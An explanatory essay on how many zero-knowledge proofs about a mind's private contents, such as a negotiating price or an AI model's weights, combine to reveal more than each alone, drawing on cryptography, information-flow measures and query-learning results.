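# How many narrow proofs about one mind add up, and whether disclosure can be limited

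## What does a zero-knowledge proof hide, and what does it leave exposed?

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and engineers now use it in private digital payments, among other things. Each proof still reveals the statement it proves, so a listener who receives many proofs about the same private facts can combine the statements. It is an open question how much a listener could learn this way about the contents of a mind, and whether anything can limit it.

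The "mind" here is the person, AI system or emulated brain (a working copy of a brain in software, which nobody has yet built) that the proofs are about, and its private contents are the secret. The verifier asks for a proof and checks it. The statement is the claim proven, for example "my lowest acceptable price is under 500". Nobody can yet prove statements about the beliefs or intentions of a whole mind. Most of what researchers know about how small disclosures add up comes from databases, web browsers and digital credentials, and applies to minds only by analogy.

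Business and law show most clearly why narrow proofs are attractive. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes parties who must either disclose far more than the fact at issue or give up the opportunity. In one case, TargetSmart, an American campaign-data firm, gave a prospective investor its source code and client information. According to TargetSmart's legal complaint, the investor represented the firm's chief competitor and passed the material on. A mind in a negotiation has the same problem, because to show that a bargain is possible it must either expose what it values or ask the other side to trust it.

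### The simulator argument

A zero-knowledge proof has three defining properties. Completeness means the verifier accepts a true statement when both sides follow the procedure. Soundness means the verifier rejects a false statement, except with negligible probability, even if the prover cheats. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns only that the statement is true, even if the verifier cheats.

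Cryptographers say that a verifier "learns nothing" if it could have produced everything it sees on its own. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes* (Villar, 2025) illustrates this with two graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The prover knows a secret relabelling of the points that turns the first graph into the second, and we assume that nobody else can find it in a reasonable time. The prover randomly scrambles the labels of the second graph and sends the resulting third graph to the verifier. The verifier then flips a coin to decide whether to ask for the relabelling that turns the first graph into the third or the one that turns the second into the third. The prover can answer either request, but a cheat who doesn't know the secret relabelling can prepare for only one, and so fails half the time. After twenty rounds, each with a fresh scramble, the cheat's chance of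 having passed them all is about one in a million.

Suppose a program, called a simulator, does not have the secret relabelling. It guesses which request the verifier will make, scrambles the corresponding graph and sends that. If the guess is right, the simulator can answer because it did the scrambling itself. Otherwise, it discards the attempt, resets the verifier and tries again. It needs two attempts on average. The records it keeps have exactly the same probability distribution as records of real conversations. The verifier could therefore compute from a forged record anything it could compute from a real one. The forged record cannot contain the secret, because the simulator never had it.

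The proof stays sound because a real prover cannot cheat by this method, since a live verifier does not start over when the prover guesses wrong. But a record of the conversation convinces no third party, because anyone could have used the method to forge it.

The simulator does, however, start with the two graphs and the assurance that a relabelling exists. Bamberger and colleagues explain that a verifier who never met the prover, and had only been told that the statement holds, could have learned as much as one who watched the proof. So the definition requires that the proof add nothing to what a verifier would know if an infallible source told them the statement was true, but it sets no limit on how much that is.

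In 1986 cryptographers found general ways to turn any conventional proof about digital data, not just graphs, into a zero-knowledge proof. Bamberger and colleagues describe the general form as a public program that reads hidden data and outputs 1 or 0. For the statement "77 is a product of two primes", the hidden data are 7 and 11, and the program checks that both are prime and that their product is 77. To prove a statement about a mind in the same way, the prover would show that *C*(*s*) = 1, where *C* is a public program and *s* is a hidden state.

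### Private inputs and revealing outputs

Zero knowledge protects the input of that program. The verifier learns nothing about *s* except what *C*(*s*) = 1 implies. Protecting the output is a separate task that requires choosing *C* so that its result implies little about *s*. A proof system cannot do this for its users, because the result is what the verifier wants to learn. A mind that proves "my lowest acceptable price is 430" reveals that price completely, even if the protocol is flawless.

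Less obvious leaks depend on what the verifier already knows. Bamberger and colleagues give the example of an employer who proves to the staff that it pays men and women equitably, without showing any salaries. Suppose the firm employs one man and one woman, and "equitable" means equal. Each of them can then work out the other's salary from their own.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that a company's language model produced a particular reply. The proofs are meant to hide the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour), its hidden instructions and its unseen reasoning. Song's definition gives the simulator everything the service already returns to the customer, including the request, the visible reply and the token counts. The guarantee therefore does not cover anything a customer can infer about the model by reading its replies.

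Song also identifies a leak in whether a proof arrives at all. A provider may serve an ordinary model, which calculates in rounded decimals, but prove the behaviour of an integer version of it. The two sometimes disagree, and an honest provider then has no valid proof to give, which is a failure of completeness. Since the disagreement depends on hidden internal values, each missing proof reveals a little about them. Song argues that any failure rate above zero lets a questioner exploit this after enough queries.

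### What a proof about a mind would need

Proving that *C*(*s*) = 1 about a mind requires reading the mind's state as data. This is possible for an AI model, because a computer already stores its weights and intermediate values as numbers, and it would also be possible for an emulated brain. Nobody can read a living human brain this way today, so the closest a person can come is to prove facts about a document that someone else has certified, such as a driving licence.

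The mind would also need a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of a large body of data, published in advance. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the prover cannot change the data afterwards but can reveal the values at chosen positions and show that they match the commitment. Without one, a mind could invent a new convenient state for every question. Even with one, an auditor could still doubt that the committed state is the one that acts. Song's proofs, for instance, establish that the provider holds a record of a correct computation, but not which machine performed it. Participants in a meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) gave much attention to proofs of which version of a model is running. Such proofs would let an auditor confirm that it is the version outside testers evaluated.

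Finally, *C* must be exact, which is difficult even for language models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that a model's ordinary arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the software, the batch size and the order of additions, and that one changed word alters every word after it. Solberg therefore built an integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, with every rounding step specified, and proved statements about that version. On a standard text, its first-choice next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The verifier therefore learns a fact about the integer version. A proof about a mind would probably also use a tidier substitute for the mind itself.

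Proofs about AI models have advanced quickly. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of tools for AI governance, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's replies, and it rated the technique as still needing research. Two months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) described FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion parameters, and hides the weights. Its proofs are about 18.8 megabytes per request, and by default each one checks a single token. Anthropic has released the code, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the resources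 needed to run the model.

Other systems prove facts about a model's training or performance. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. They also list zkLLMPoT, which certifies that a committed model reaches a stated score on inputs an auditor chose.

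PANDA, a system presented in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), comes nearest to proving a trait. It was built to prove that a hidden network is fair, or that small changes to an input will not change its answer. PANDA needed five minutes for networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick is over 100,000 times larger. So a provider can now prove that a very large model wrote a particular output, while proofs about how a network is disposed to behave cover small networks and properties with a clear mathematical definition.

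### Why an intention is harder to prove than a price

If the mind's state contains a lowest acceptable price, the claim "My lowest acceptable price is under 500" can be checked by comparing two numbers. There is no agreed program for checking "I intend to keep this agreement", because its truth depends on what the mind would do in circumstances that have not arisen, and on what would count as keeping the agreement in each of them. Another difficulty is that a cryptographic commitment fixes the mind's state at one moment, and that state will change if the mind goes on learning.

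One could replace the intention with something computable. For example, the mind could prove that its committed state kept the agreement in all of a thousand simulated temptations. The proof would be sound for those cases, but the mind might still defect in the next one.

Another option is to let a person or an expert panel judge whether the state amounts to a sincere intention, but a theorem is an obstacle to doing this in zero knowledge. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that no method can verify, in zero knowledge, every claim that can only be checked by consulting an outside source, such as a physician or a laboratory. In their example, a verifier who wants to confirm that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test must submit the molecule, which reveals its structure. The theorem also rules out a much weaker guarantee, that the verifier cannot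 recover the whole secret. But it concerns methods meant to work for every outside source, so it may not apply to particular kinds of judgment.

Chiesa and colleagues also give a remedy in which the judge digitally signs each answer, so the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds the right signed answers. But the judge sees the questions, which for a mind means revealing its contents to the judge. Both sides must then trust the judge to be discreet as well as honest.

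People can convince each other of their intentions without cryptographic proofs. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) use the term "mental proof" for observable actions that certify unobservable facts about a mind. They argue that an action can do this because it demands more than a deceiver would be willing to give, or because it is nearly impossible without the knowledge in question. A sincere apology combines the two, since it takes effort and shows that the offender understands the harm. Such evidence needs no access to the brain, but it rests on assumptions about how much effort thinking takes. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that AI weakens it by making a thoughtful apology easy to produce. A cryptographic proof of sincerity would not depend on effort in this way, but it would need a definition of sincerity, which an apology does not.

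### Repeated, simultaneous and restarted proofs

Everything so far concerns a single proof. Whether zero knowledge itself survives repetition depends on how the proofs are run.

The zero-knowledge guarantee holds for proofs run one after another if zero knowledge is defined strictly enough. The original 1985 definition was too weak. Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren later showed that it suffices to require the simulator to succeed whatever information the verifier already has. The records of earlier proofs then count as prior information in each later one.

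Proofs that run at the same time can fail to be zero-knowledge even under the stronger definition. Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk showed this with contrived protocols. Suppose a prover offers either to solve one hard puzzle for the verifier or to set the verifier a fresh puzzle of the same kind and reveal a secret if the verifier solves it. In a single session, the verifier cannot solve the puzzle, so it learns nothing. With two sessions open, the verifier can take the puzzle from one, have the prover solve it in the other, and use the answer to get the secret. More natural protocols have a subtler problem. The simulator works by sending the verifier back to the start, and when many sessions overlap, restarting one disturbs the others, so the work can grow out of control. Cryptographers have designed protocols that remain zero-knowledge in this concurrent setting, but they usually need extra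 rounds of messages or assumptions about timing.

Repetition is a practical concern for existing proofs about AI models. Solberg's system is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals some values from the computation, and Solberg estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve does hide the weights, but according to Solberg, one commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. Song proposes a commitment that has no such limit, although the zero-knowledge argument for the fastest version is still unfinished.

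Resetting the prover is more dangerous still. Villar sets out a standard proof that the prover knows a secret number *x*. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends a disguised form of it. The verifier replies with a challenge *c*, and the prover answers with *t* = *r* + *cx*, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime *q*. Because *r* is random and used once, the answer gives nothing away. If the prover ever uses the same *r* with two different challenges, the verifier can subtract one answer from the other and solve for the secret:

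*x* = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁), modulo *q*.

With toy values *q* = 11, *x* = 7 and *r* = 4, the challenges 2 and 5 produce the answers 7 and 6. The challenges differ by 3 and the answers by −1, so the verifier can find the secret by solving 3*x* = −1 modulo 11, which gives *x* = 7.

Cryptographers rely on this calculation when they prove soundness. They imagine stopping the prover just after its first message, making two copies, and giving each a different challenge. If the two answers together reveal the secret, the prover must have known it. This is only a thought experiment with a human prover, but someone could actually do it to an AI system or an emulated brain by restoring it from a saved state, since the restored mind would pick the same "random" number again.

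Anyone who can read the saved state already has the secret and doesn't need the trick. The threat comes from a party that can restart the mind but not read it, such as a company that hosts it inside sealed hardware, or a verifier who can make it crash and wait for the backup to load. In 2000, Canetti, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali constructed protocols for this case, with a property they called resettable zero knowledge. In outline, the verifier must commit to its challenges before the prover begins, and the prover uses a secret key to compute its random choices from that commitment. If the verifier restarts the prover and changes the challenges, the random choices change too, and the subtraction no longer works. Restored minds and parallel copies create another problem, because each can answer without knowing what the others have already proven.

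Suppose, though, that a mind has a protocol that withstands all of this. It proves to a buyer that its lowest acceptable price is under 450, that the price is at least 425, that it is a multiple of 10, and that it is not 440. Although all four proofs are perfect, the buyer now knows that the price is 430. No better protocol could have prevented this, because a simulator for the series receives the four statements as input and could work out the price from them before forging any messages.

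## How much do several proofs reveal together?

The buyer in that example found the price by elimination, so we can measure what each proof revealed by counting the prices it ruled out. Suppose the buyer initially thought the price was equally likely to be any whole number from 400 to 499. The proof that it is under 450 leaves 50 of those 100 candidates. The proof that it is at least 425 leaves 25, the proof that it is a multiple of 10 leaves 430 and 440, and the last proof leaves only 430.

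When the candidates are not equally likely, the verifier does the same thing with probabilities. After a proof, every secret that contradicts the statement drops to zero. The verifier divides the probabilities of the others by *p*, their combined prior probability, so that they add up to 1 again:

posterior(*s*) = prior(*s*) / *p* if the statement is true of *s*, and 0 if it is not.

Proving a statement with prior probability *p* gives the verifier log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is one bit if *p* is 1/2 and three bits if *p* is 1/8. The buyer gained 1, 1, 3.64 and 1 bits from the four proofs, where each *p* takes the earlier proofs into account. The total is 6.64 bits, the amount needed to pick out one value from a hundred.

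This measure can be understood through a verifier's chance of guessing some fact about the secret. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a single answer can improve that chance. For an exact answer with prior probability *p*, the largest possible improvement is a factor of 1/*p*, whatever the fact. So if a mind proves a statement that had a prior probability of 1/8, no guess about that mind becomes more than eight times as likely to succeed.

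How much a proof reveals depends on how likely the verifier already thought the statement was, so a mind cannot judge its losses by counting proofs. Proving a statement to which the verifier gave one chance in a thousand reveals almost 10 bits. Proving one to which it gave 99% reveals about 0.0145 bits, so nearly 700 independent statements of that kind would be needed to reveal as much as the first.

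The elimination rule assumes that the secret doesn't change between proofs, that the verifier chose the question, and that the mind would have responded whatever the answer was. If the mind instead volunteers that its price is under 450, the verifier may wonder why it didn't say "under 440", so the choice of statement becomes a further clue.

The rule also assumes that the verifier has unlimited computing power. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) explicitly adopts this worst case, noting that a real adversary might not be able to work out efficiently which secrets remain possible. For example, the product of two large primes determines those primes, so once the product is public, this measure counts the primes as already disclosed, even if nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The number of bits is therefore an upper limit, sometimes a very loose one,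 on what a verifier can infer in practice.

### Entropy and the guessing chance

Someone who is deciding whether to allow a question does not yet know the answer, and so has to average over the possible ones. Quantitative information flow, the field that measures how much a program's output reveals about its secret input, offers two main ways to do this. Shannon entropy is the average number of bits a verifier would gain by learning the whole secret:

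*H* = Σ prior(*s*) × log₂(1/prior(*s*)), summed over every possible secret *s*.

It is roughly the number of well-chosen yes/no questions that the verifier would still need, on average. The guessing chance is simply the probability of the likeliest secret:

*V* = max prior(*s*).

For a hundred equally likely prices, the entropy is 6.64 bits and the chance of guessing the right one on the first try is 1%. Each figure determines the other when all secrets are equally likely, but with an uneven distribution the entropy can be high even when the first guess is likely to be right.

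Smith shows this with two programs that take a secret number, here one of 64 binary digits. The first program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine digits. Measured by entropy, the first program looks slightly safer, because it leaves 55.8 bits unknown on average and the second leaves 55. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while after the second a verifier has about one chance in 36 quadrillion of guessing the rest. Smith therefore argues for basing the theory on the chance of guessing the secret.

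The guessing chance also misses some differences in risk. Smith considers a second program that prints everything except the last three bits, so eight candidates always remain. Its average guessing chance is 1/8, almost the same as the first program's. If the verifier can guess several times, the second program is worse, because eight guesses always succeed. If a wrong guess raises an alarm, the first program may be worse, because the verifier knows when it has the answer and can avoid guessing when it doesn't. A mind should track the guessing chance if it fears a single decisive guess, and also the entropy if it faces long questioning.

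Both measures have a simple limit. Suppose a mind answers *k* yes/no questions. There are at most 2^*k* possible patterns of answers, and this has two consequences:

- The answers remove at most *k* bits of entropy on average.
- The answers multiply the average guessing chance by at most 2^*k*.

The first limit holds because the average loss equals the entropy of the pattern of answers, and 2^*k* patterns can have at most *k* bits of entropy. For the second, the verifier's best guess for each pattern is the likeliest secret that fits it. Each guess adds that secret's prior probability to the overall chance of success, and none of these probabilities exceeds *V*, so the total is at most 2^*k* × *V*. Smith proves that when the secrets are equally likely and the answers exact, the multiplier is exactly the number of patterns that can occur.

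If a mind's private contents run to billions of bits, the first limit means that a thousand yes/no proofs can reveal only a tiny fraction of them on average. But the fact a verifier wants to know may be very small, so a few proofs could reveal all of it. A price among a hundred equally likely values holds 6.64 bits, and the choice between two equally likely allegiances holds one.

### Two questions about a birthday

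*Modeling, Quantifying, and Limiting Adversary Knowledge* (Mardziel, 2015) gives an example in which the averages look harmless but some people still lose a great deal of privacy. A website knows that a user was born between 1960 and 1996 and wants to learn the user's birth year, birthday and gender. Mardziel treats all 37 years, 365 days and two genders as equally likely, which makes 27,010 combinations. The entropy is log₂ 27,010 = 14.721 bits, and the website has a 1 in 27,010 chance of guessing the right combination.

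With the days numbered from 0 to 364, the site asks on day 100 whether the user's birthday is in the next seven days, counting that day. A yes has probability 7/365 and leaves days 100 to 106. A no has probability 358/365 and leaves the rest of the year. On average, the answer reveals

(7/365) × log₂(365/7) + (358/365) × log₂(365/358) = 0.137 bits,

and the entropy falls to 14.584. The site asks again on day 101, when the seven days run from 101 to 107. This time the entropy falls by only 0.038 bits, to 14.546. The two answers can combine in four ways:

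| Answers on days 100 and 101 | Birthdays left | Share of users | Bits revealed | Chance of guessing all three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 101 to 106 | 6 in 365 | 5.93 | 1 in 444 |
| Yes, no | 100 only | 1 in 365 | 8.51 | 1 in 74 |
| No, yes | 107 only | 1 in 365 | 8.51 | 1 in 74 |
| No, no | the other 357 days | 357 in 365 | 0.03 | 1 in 26,418 |

Anyone whose two answers differ has revealed their exact birthday. The site still has to guess among 37 birth years and two genders, so its chance of getting all three facts right is 1 in 74. The average chance is 4 in 27,010, or about 1 in 6,750, so these users are about 91 times as exposed as the average suggests.

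The average guessing chance doubles with each question, reaching the limit of a 2^*k*-fold increase, even though the entropy barely changes. Each of the four answer patterns contributes 1 in 27,010 to that average, so the two patterns that identify the day supply half of it, although they apply to only 2 users in 365.

### Average loss and individual loss

Mardziel concludes that an average describes the risk to a population but may be of no use to a particular member, who could be the unlucky one. Bielova similarly observes in *Dynamic Leakage* that most measures do not specify what an attacker learns from one concrete output. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) adds that a program could pass as secure because its average leakage is small, even though some runs leak the whole secret.

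Even the average chance of guessing correctly can hide differences in how much individual answers reveal. Saeidian and colleagues compare two partly random methods of answering a question about three equally likely secrets. With both, the verifier guesses correctly two times in three. With the first, every answer leaves the verifier exactly 2/3 sure, while with the second, one answer in six identifies the secret with certainty. A hospital might accept the first method but reject the second.

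Smith's election example shows the same problem. Six people each vote for one of two candidates, with every combination of votes equally likely. Publishing the tally raises an outsider's average chance of guessing all six votes from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64. But a unanimous tally reveals everyone's vote, while a three-three split leaves 20 possible combinations.

The most that a mind can lose depends on how unusual it is. Any set of proofs that fully identifies a secret *s* reveals log₂(1/prior(*s*)) bits in total, where prior(*s*) is the probability the verifier gave *s* beforehand. This total is small if the mind's private contents are exactly what the verifier expected, and large if the mind has a rare trait. Entropy is the average of these totals, so it understates how much an unusual mind can lose.

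### Why the prices of separate proofs do not add up

Assigning each statement a fixed number of bits and adding them up can give the wrong total, even for very small secrets. Mardziel describes two parties who compare private numbers from 1 to 10. One party's number is 5, and the other's is both at most 5 and at least 5. Taken alone, "at most 5" leaves five candidates and reveals log₂(10/5) = 1 bit, while "at least 5" leaves six and reveals log₂(10/6) = 0.74 bits. These add up to 1.74 bits, but together the statements leave only the number 5 and reveal log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

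The missing 1.58 bits come from pricing the second statement as if the first proof had never happened. Among the numbers 1 to 5, only one is at least 5. After the first proof, "at least 5" therefore has a probability of 1/5 and gives 2.32 bits, which brings the total to 3.32. The correct rule is to price each statement given everything already proven or, equivalently, to price all of them as a single statement:

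total = log₂(1 / probability that all the statements are true).

Two proofs can also reveal less together than the sum of what each would reveal alone. If a mind has proven that its number is at most 5, then proving "at most 8" reveals nothing more, although it would have revealed 0.32 bits on its own. In the reverse order, "at most 8" reveals 0.32 bits and "at most 5" then reveals another 0.68. The total is 1 bit either way, so the order affects only how much of the loss we attribute to each proof.

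Adding up the bits that each statement reveals on its own gives the right total when the statements are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other. The total is too low when one statement makes the other less likely, and too high when it makes the other more likely. In the birthday example, a no on day 101 reveals only 0.028 bits by itself, because nearly everyone would say no. After a yes on day 100, the same answer reveals 2.81 bits and identifies the day. The buyer's last proof, that the price is not 440, would have revealed 0.0145 bits at the start, but it revealed a full bit once only two candidates remained.

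Unlike one person's loss, the average entropy lost to two questions is never more than the sum of the averages for each. "Is it at most 5?" and "Is it at least 5?" remove 1 and 0.97 bits on average when asked separately, and 1.36 bits when asked together. A designer who sets an allowance for a whole population can therefore add the averages without underestimating the average loss. But the person whose number is 5 still loses 3.32 bits, well over the 1.97 that such a designer would have allowed for.

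Measuring disclosure by the increase in the chance of guessing the secret can mislead in another way. Smith points out that a password test ("Is it exactly *g*?") and a comparison ("Is it greater than *g*?") score the same on this measure, since each has two possible answers and so doubles the average guessing chance when all secrets are equally likely. But ten password tests can produce only eleven patterns of answers, because after one succeeds the remaining answers are predictable. With 1,024 equally likely secrets, these tests raise the average guessing chance to 11 in 1,024, while ten well-chosen comparisons produce 1,024 patterns and identify the secret. Entropy differs between the two from the first question. The first password test yields about 0.011 bits on average, and a comparison that halves the range yields one bit.

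An observer can also collect several clues to one secret without asking for them. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, study Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, on a network of moving devices. When a user's route breaks, the user has to run the protocol again, which gives an observer another clue to the same sender. The combined system quickly becomes too large to analyse exactly, so Kawamoto and colleagues use the leakage of each run to calculate bounds on the total. Analysing a mind that gives many proofs would probably require similar approximations, since nobody could list all its possible states and check each one against every statement.

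### How the result depends on the verifier's prior

Every figure so far depends on what the verifier believed beforehand. A verifier who thought every day equally likely gains 5.70 bits from a yes on day 100. A friend who knew that the birthday fell between days 90 and 119 gains 2.10 bits from the same yes, and a friend who knew the exact day gains none. Background knowledge can also make an answer more revealing. A verifier who knew that the birthday fell between days 106 and 305 gains 7.64 bits, because only day 106 fits both that knowledge and the yes.

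The example also shows that the number of bits a proof reveals doesn't measure the risk that remains. The friend who gained 2.10 bits ends up with the same seven candidates as the verifier who gained 5.70. A verifier whose chance of guessing correctly rises from one in a million to one in a thousand gains about 10 bits, while one who goes from an even chance to certainty gains one. Mardziel therefore tracks the verifier's chance of guessing correctly as well as how much each question changes it.

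By some measures, a true statement can even appear to leave the verifier knowing less. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) examines a case of Bielova's, restated here with prices. A buyer thinks that a seller's lowest price is 500 with probability 7/8, and 400 or 300 with probability 1/16 each. The seller proves that it is not 500. The buyer has clearly learned something, yet the buyer's entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1, and the chance of guessing the price correctly falls from 7/8 to 1/2.

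Soares and colleagues explain that the ordinary calculation uses the prior both as the belief that guides the buyer's guess and as the standard for judging that guess. After the proof, the buyer's updated knowledge is a better standard. By that standard, the old guess of 500 had no chance of being right, and the new guess has one chance in two. The log₂(1/*p*) measure also shows a gain, of 3 bits.

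The apparent loss also disappears on average. If the buyer asks whether the price is 500, there is a 7/8 chance of a yes, which reveals the price, and a 1/8 chance of a no, which leaves the buyer with an even chance of guessing it. The buyer's average chance of guessing correctly rises from 14/16 to 15/16. This is far less than the doubling that the general limit allows, because the buyer was already likely to guess correctly.

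A mind usually has to estimate what the verifier believes. Mardziel suggests starting from public statistics, such as census data, and allowing for any inside information the verifier may have. Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, use a similar birthday example and acknowledge that its uniform prior is unlikely to match a real population. Estimating a verifier's beliefs about a mind would be harder, because no census records how often AI systems or emulated brains hold a given intention.

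A mind that wrongly assumes the verifier knows little may treat a proof as one small clue when it is the last one the verifier needs. Mardziel proposes refusing any question that could push the guessing chance above a threshold, and suggests checking the threshold against several possible priors instead of one. The limit of 2^*k* holds for every prior, so the mind doesn't need to estimate one. But it limits only the average, and it is a multiple of a guessing chance that the mind may not know.

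## What changes when each question depends on the last answer?

The ten comparisons that identify one secret among 1,024 work only if the verifier chooses each one after seeing the previous answer. Suppose a mind's lowest acceptable price is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, and the mind will prove whether that price is below any threshold the verifier names. The verifier starts with 512. If the price is below 512, the verifier asks about 256 next, and otherwise about 768. Each proof halves the number of candidates, so the tenth leaves one. For a price of 430, the thresholds are 512, 256, 384, 448, 416, 432, 424, 428, 430 and 431.

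A verifier who must name all its thresholds in advance needs 1,023 of them to be sure of finding the price. The answer is the same for prices 430 and 431 at every threshold except 431, so without that threshold the verifier cannot tell them apart. Each of the 1,023 pairs of neighbouring prices needs its own threshold for the same reason. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, prove a more general version that also allows for false answers. At best, ten fixed thresholds divide the range into 11 blocks of about 93 prices, which yields about 3.5 bits, compared with 10 bits for ten adaptive questions.

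The verifier doesn't have to adapt at every step. It could submit 31 thresholds at once, which divide the range into 32 blocks of 32 prices, and then 31 more within the right block, for a total of 62 proofs. Five rounds of three thresholds would take only 15 proofs. A mind that accepted questions only in batches would therefore still expose its price fairly quickly, unless it allowed only one batch.

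### How the gain depends on the permitted statements

If the mind will prove any statement about its price, the verifier can find the price with a fixed list of ten questions, each asking whether one of its ten binary digits is 1. In binary, 430 is 0110101110, and the halving questions reveal these digits in order, with "below" meaning 0 and "not below" meaning 1. The verifier had to adapt only because the halving questions compare the price with a threshold. "Is it below 256?" gives the second digit if the first is 0, but if the first is 1, the verifier has to ask about 768 instead.

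Adapting barely helps if the mind answers only questions of the form "Is it exactly *v*?" In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) shows that even an adaptive verifier may need 1,023 such questions to identify one of 1,024 prices, because each "no" eliminates only one. The adaptive verifier can stop at the first "yes", so it needs about 512 questions on average. In *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries*, Fraknói, Márton and colleagues (2021) study questions that may each name up to *k* values. With *k* = 16 and truthful answers, 67 questions are enough for 1,024 prices. The verifier first asks about up to 62 groups of 16. If every answer is "no", 32 prices remain, and five more questions narrow them to one by halving.

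There is a general limit on how many questions adapting can save. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) considers a fixed list of every question that an adaptive verifier might ask under any sequence of answers. When answers are exact, asking the whole list reveals at least as much as the adaptive strategy. Halving uses ten thresholds for any one price but 1,023 different thresholds across all prices, so the fixed list is about a hundred times as long.

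When few questions are available, choosing each one based on the last answer makes little difference. Boreale and Pampaloni describe an attacker who wants to find one patient among ten anonymous hospital records and can ask for the patient's postcode, age and discharge date. One adaptive two-question strategy reveals 2.45 bits on average. Asking all three questions reveals 2.92 bits, so one extra question makes up for not adapting.

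The difference can also be enormous. In another of their examples, one of many numbered envelopes contains a secret, and every other envelope contains the number of the one with the secret. Someone who can read each envelope before choosing the next needs to open at most two, while someone who must choose in advance has to open practically all of them to be sure of finding the secret. A mind would have the same problem if a harmless-looking answer showed the verifier which question to ask next.

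A verifier can learn faster by basing each question on the last answer, but Boreale and Pampaloni prove that this doesn't increase the maximum it can eventually learn. That maximum depends only on which secrets the permitted questions cannot tell apart. For instance, if a mind answers threshold questions only at multiples of 16, no strategy can narrow the price to fewer than 16 values. Checking a set of questions for leaks can be hard, however. Boreale and Pampaloni show that when a compact formula describes the questions, deciding whether any of them reveals anything is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case.

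### Learning a rule

The secret may be a rule instead of a number, such as the conditions under which a mind would sign a contract. Angluin studies how a learner can identify such a rule exactly using several kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner describes one case and asks whether the rule covers it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule and either learns that it is correct or receives a counterexample, a case where the proposed rule and the true rule disagree. In the price example, the rule is "accept any offer of at least 430", and each threshold question is a membership query.

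Suppose a contract can contain any of 20 optional clauses. The mind will sign if the contract includes at least one of three particular combinations of clauses, and extra clauses never put it off. There are about a million possible contracts, but Angluin gives a method that finds the rule with very few questions:

1. The learner proposes that the mind would sign nothing, and receives as a counterexample a contract that the mind would sign.
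2. It removes the clauses one at a time, asks after each removal whether the mind would still sign, and puts a clause back if the answer is no. The clauses that remain form one of the three combinations.
3. It proposes a rule made up of the combinations found so far, receives a contract that this rule misses, and repeats the second step until the proposal is correct.

This takes at most four equivalence queries and 60 membership queries.

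The method depends on counterexamples. Angluin describes a family of rules with 20 clauses and 11 combinations that may take at least 1,023 queries of these two kinds to learn if the replies are only yes or no. With counterexamples, 12 equivalence queries and 220 membership queries are enough. A zero-knowledge proof that a proposed rule is wrong would not supply a counterexample, which gives the mind some protection. But a verifier might find counterexamples by watching which contracts the mind signs. Angluin shows that a learner can also replace each equivalence query with a batch of randomly drawn cases, although the learned rule is then only probably close to the true one.

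### Finding a few rare traits

Group testing speeds up the search for a few rare items among many. The economist Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 for finding syphilis among American army recruits. A laboratory would mix blood from several men, test the mixture, and test the men individually only if the result was positive. A verifier can similarly ask a mind to prove whether it has any of the traits on a list. Angluin calls this a disjointness query, because the answer shows whether two sets have no members in common.

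Suppose the verifier knows that a mind has exactly three of 1,024 possible traits. It asks whether the mind has any trait in one half of the list. It keeps that half if the answer is yes and the other half if the answer is no, then splits what remains in the same way. After ten questions, it has found one trait. It sets that trait aside and repeats the search for the other two, finding all three in 30 questions. Asking about the traits one by one could take more than a thousand. There are about 178 million ways to choose three traits from 1,024, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 28 yes/no questions.

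The fixed list of ten binary digits can't distinguish a mind with traits 1 and 2 from a mind with only trait 3, since those numbers in binary are 01, 10 and 11. Longer fixed lists can avoid this ambiguity. Group testing also loses its advantage when traits are common. If a mind has half of the traits on the list, almost every group contains at least one of them, so a yes reveals very little.

### What wrong answers cost the verifier

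Even a sound proof can mislead the verifier if it is about a simplified substitute whose answer differs from the mind's. A mind could also answer some questions without proof. Would a few wrong answers protect it?

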